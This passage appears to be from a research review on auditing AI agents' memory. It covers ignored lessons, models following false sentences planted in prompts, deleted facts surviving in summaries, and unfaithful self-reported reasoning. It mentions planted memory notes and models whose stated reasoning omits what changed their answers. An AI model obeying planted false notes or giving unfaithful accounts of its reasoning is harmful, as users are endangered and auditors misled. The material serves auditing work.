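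The pattern held for models of different sizes and for newer ones such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro. Zhao and colleagues found three causes: many lessons were too vague to guide an action, the models gave more weight to the immediate situation than to retrieved text, and for some tasks their training was already sufficient. However, the researchers mostly compared success rates, so they could have missed cases in which a corrupted lesson changed the agent's actions without making it fail.

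A memory can also affect behaviour without guiding it. *Memory That Changes Action Is Not Memory That Guides It* (2026) makes this distinction for robots whose actions depend on earlier events. A robot that moves differently after someone alters its memory might only be confused. A stronger test is to give the robot the memory of a different past and check whether it takes the action that would be correct given that past.

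If an agent fails to use something it was told, the information may have been lost before the model read the prompt. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (2026) looks for the faulty stage by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect ones. Suppose an agent answers 60% of questions correctly, 75% with a perfect search of its own notes, and 90% when given exactly the right information. The 15 points gained from perfect search suggest errors in searching, the next 15 suggest errors in writing the notes, and the remaining 10 suggest that the model misused information it had. The paper treats such gaps as evidence of the likely faulty stage, not as an exact breakdown of the errors.

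### When the prompt contradicts the weights

The result of a replacement test depends partly on how readily the model accepts a false statement. A 2021 study found that models kept their trained answers about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted those answers. A 2024 study found that models followed the contradicting text about 96% of the time. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) attributes the difference largely to the passages. The 2021 study swapped one name for another, which left the passages slightly incoherent, while the 2024 study used fluent text written for the purpose.

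Jeripity Venkata put false sentences in front of 450 factual questions, such as who directed a film. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the false sentence 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models gave their own answer before seeing the sentence, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Well-known facts were harder to override. Llama 4 Maverick, after first giving its own answer, followed the false sentence for 84.6% of the most obscure facts but only 53.8% of the best-known ones.

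Instructions made a larger difference. The five models almost always followed the sentence when told to use only the document, and followed it between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. Telling a model to ignore the prompt's claims therefore does not guarantee that it will.

This study has one author. Its two main conditions differ in the model's earlier answer, and the second also included a statement that a new source disagreed. The sentences were in the prompt from the start, so the figures don't include errors in searching a memory store.

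Such figures can be unstable, as tests of older and smaller models show. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) gave 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters prompts such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Larger models gave the memorised answer more often, although the pattern varied between model families. Adding a fluent passage that supported the false claim made every model agree with it more often, typically by 19 percentage points.

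Changing only the wording of the question changed how often a model gave the memorised answer by as much as 95 percentage points (the paper's abstract gives 80). In one model with 2.8 billion parameters, putting an unrelated paragraph about plant cells between the false claim and the question raised agreement with the claim from 29% to 93%, but such text lowered agreement in some other model families. Some of the apparent trust in the prompt was also due to ignorance, because several small models knew none of the book authors in the test and so had no memorised answer to give instead.

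Neither the agent's notes nor its training should always take priority. *Task Matters* (2025) argues that the right choice depends on the task, and finds that a conflict between the two lowers performance whenever a task requires knowledge, even if the model should rely only on its training. The robot should follow the note about the new arm, because its training can't have included a repair made last week, but it should ignore a planted note that says hands are safe to grip. An auditor can't infer either behaviour from published averages, and has to run the test with the agent's own prompt, its usual wording and the notes that matter.

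### Deleting a fact from the store

Someone who deletes a note from an agent's memory store usually wants the agent to stop using the information in it. Deletion can't achieve this if the model's weights hold the same information, or if a developer has already trained the model on the store. A more common problem is that copies remain elsewhere in the store.

*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes how derived memories arise. A typical agent retrieves old memories and shows them to a language model along with new messages. The model then writes new memories, which the agent may retrieve when it writes the next ones. In one run, 2,795 turns of conversation led to 967 derived memories. Version 2.2.1 of mem0, a widely used memory program, wrote the text of deleted memories into a history table, and backups can keep everything.

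*AfterDeleteBench* (2026) tests for such copies with invented secrets, which a model can't know from training. The agent receives a secret and builds its memory, and then the original record is deleted. If the agent can still give the secret, the store must still contain it, for example in a summary. *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) traces leaks to either the original records or the summaries, and compares five ways of deleting. One of them removes the original text but leaves the summaries and the numeric representations used for searching.

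Even in a store without summaries, a deleted fact can sometimes be inferred from the entries that remain. If someone deletes "The arm reaches 6 inches" but leaves "The shelf is 11 inches away" and "The shelf is 5 inches out of reach", the arm's reach follows from the other two, so it is now entailed knowledge. *MemCut* (2026) measured this with 456 facts. Deleting the entries that stated a fact lowered the assistants' accuracy by 12 to 50 points, but the fact could still be recovered from the remaining entries in 85% to 99% of cases. When related entries were also found and deleted, recovery was still possible in 48% to 86% of cases. In one system that stored only the original messages, without summaries, 59% to 62% of the facts were still recoverable after this second deletion.

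If each entry has a provenance record listing the entries it came from, a program can follow the links from a deleted message to every summary and lesson based on it. In *MemLeak* (2026), which tested memories made of text and images, tracking provenance reduced leaks after deletion from 48.7% to 12.0%. Using a second model to check the remaining images for hints of the deleted facts reduced leaks to 2.0%. But that model flagged 21% of the remaining images, so removing everything it flagged would also delete a lot of other material.

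The accuracy of the links depends on the program that writes them. If ten old entries were in the prompt when the model wrote a summary, the program can list all ten as sources even if the model used only two. Deleting every summary linked to a message would then destroy unrelated knowledge. Asking the model which entries it used could produce a shorter list, but nobody would know whether that list was right. Rebuilding a summary from the remaining sources is often safer, but it is possible only if the agent has kept them.

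There are other reasons to keep the originals. Du warns that each round of summarising can lose rare details. An agent with 50 interactions a day might compress its history three times in a week, and could by then have lost a single early instruction never to call the production database. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026), agents that could choose what to do with their memories mostly kept the original episodes, and did better on a series of puzzles than agents forced to merge them. Keeping originals makes mistakes easier to trace, but leaves more private information to delete.

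An auditor can use provenance records to identify which copies of an entry to remove together in a removal test, but the records can't show that the agent acted on that entry.

### The agent's own account

An auditor can also ask the agent which note it used, or read the reasoning it wrote before it answered. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) gives agents lessons with links to the earlier runs behind them. Under the paper's rules, opening a run counts as affecting what the agent did next if the agent says it took information from the run, or if it acts on information that only the run supplied. The second kind of evidence is stronger. If the agent uses a measurement that appears only in the run, the measurement must have come from there, whereas the agent's statement about its sources may be inaccurate.

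*Position* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2023 studies which found that the reasoning a model writes often doesn't reflect how it reaches its decisions. Such reasoning can be relevant and well argued but still leave out what changed the answer.

The auditor can check this with the replacement test. Suppose that in the earlier example, the agent's explanations mentioned the note for 33 of the 55 answers that changed when the auditor falsified it, and for 18 of the 45 that did not. The explanations then omitted 22 of the 55 notes that could change the answer. A mention is also weak evidence of an effect, because 65% of the answers with a mention (33 of 51) changed after replacement, compared with 55% of all 100 answers.

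Reasoning that the model writes before its answer is part of the context, so an auditor can test it in the same way as a note. If the auditor changes "the arm reaches 6 inches" to "9 inches" partway through the reasoning and the model continues to the same answer, that step probably didn't determine it. If the answer changes, the step had an effect, but the model may also have relied on something it never wrote down. Asking for reasons can itself alter the answer, just as it altered the performance of the volunteers who ran the simulated sugar factory. The auditor should therefore use the same request for an explanation in every run.

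### Writing implicit knowledge out for people to check

Liu and colleagues propose that people and AI systems write down implicit knowledge in a form that experts can validate. They use "implicit" for knowledge that people have never documented, such as how an experienced programmer finds a fault. A textbook fact in a model's weights would be explicit in their sense, although nobody can read it there. Each written item, which they call a Knowledge Object, contains a claim, the evidence for it, the conditions under which it applies, and a record of who has checked it.

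In their example, a programming assistant advises against letting all parts of a program share one database connection, because this causes errors above 100 requests per second. The written item limits the claim to certain Java applications and cites 12 reports of failures. An engineer, Alice, has checked it for web services. Her colleague Bob later finds an exception and adds it, so the next user sees the claim and its limits.

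This has advantages over a confident answer with no record, because an expert can compare the claim with the failure reports and the correction remains available to others. Liu and colleagues also answer the objection that people can't check everything an AI system produces. They say routine items can be labelled "unvalidated" while experts concentrate on the important ones, and one engineer's check can save 99 others from repeating it. They argue against relying on models to check themselves, because a model will miss errors it makes consistently and a person has to take responsibility in high-stakes work.

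The main difficulty is that the model may not use the written claim. Alice can confirm that shared connections cause errors, but this doesn't show that the model gave its advice for that reason. The model might advise against them because the phrase "shared connection" often appears near complaints in its training data, and then give the same advice for a small program where one shared connection works well.

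The paper gives two inconsistent accounts of where the items come from. It first says that they make visible what an AI system learned in training, but later says that they come from records of people and AI working together, not from the model's existing knowledge. If the second account is right, it matters less whether an item describes the weights correctly, because the item has its own evidence and people can use it without the model. But then the proposal doesn't make the knowledge in the weights any easier to read.

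The agent could retrieve the validated item and put it in its prompt, so that future answers rely on the written version. They might not, because the agents that Zhao and colleagues tested often ignored condensed lessons. Knowledge Objects might work better because they are more specific than many of those lessons, and vagueness was one reason the agents ignored the lessons. Liu and colleagues report no experiment on this, but they suggest pilot projects to test whether validated items reduce errors more than unvalidated text.

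Such a pilot could include the replacement test, in which an engineer changes the limit in the database item from 100 requests per second to 1,000, asks about a program that makes 500, and sees whether the advice changes. If it doesn't, the item is still useful to human readers because Alice validated it, but her validation gives them no assurance about the assistant's answers.
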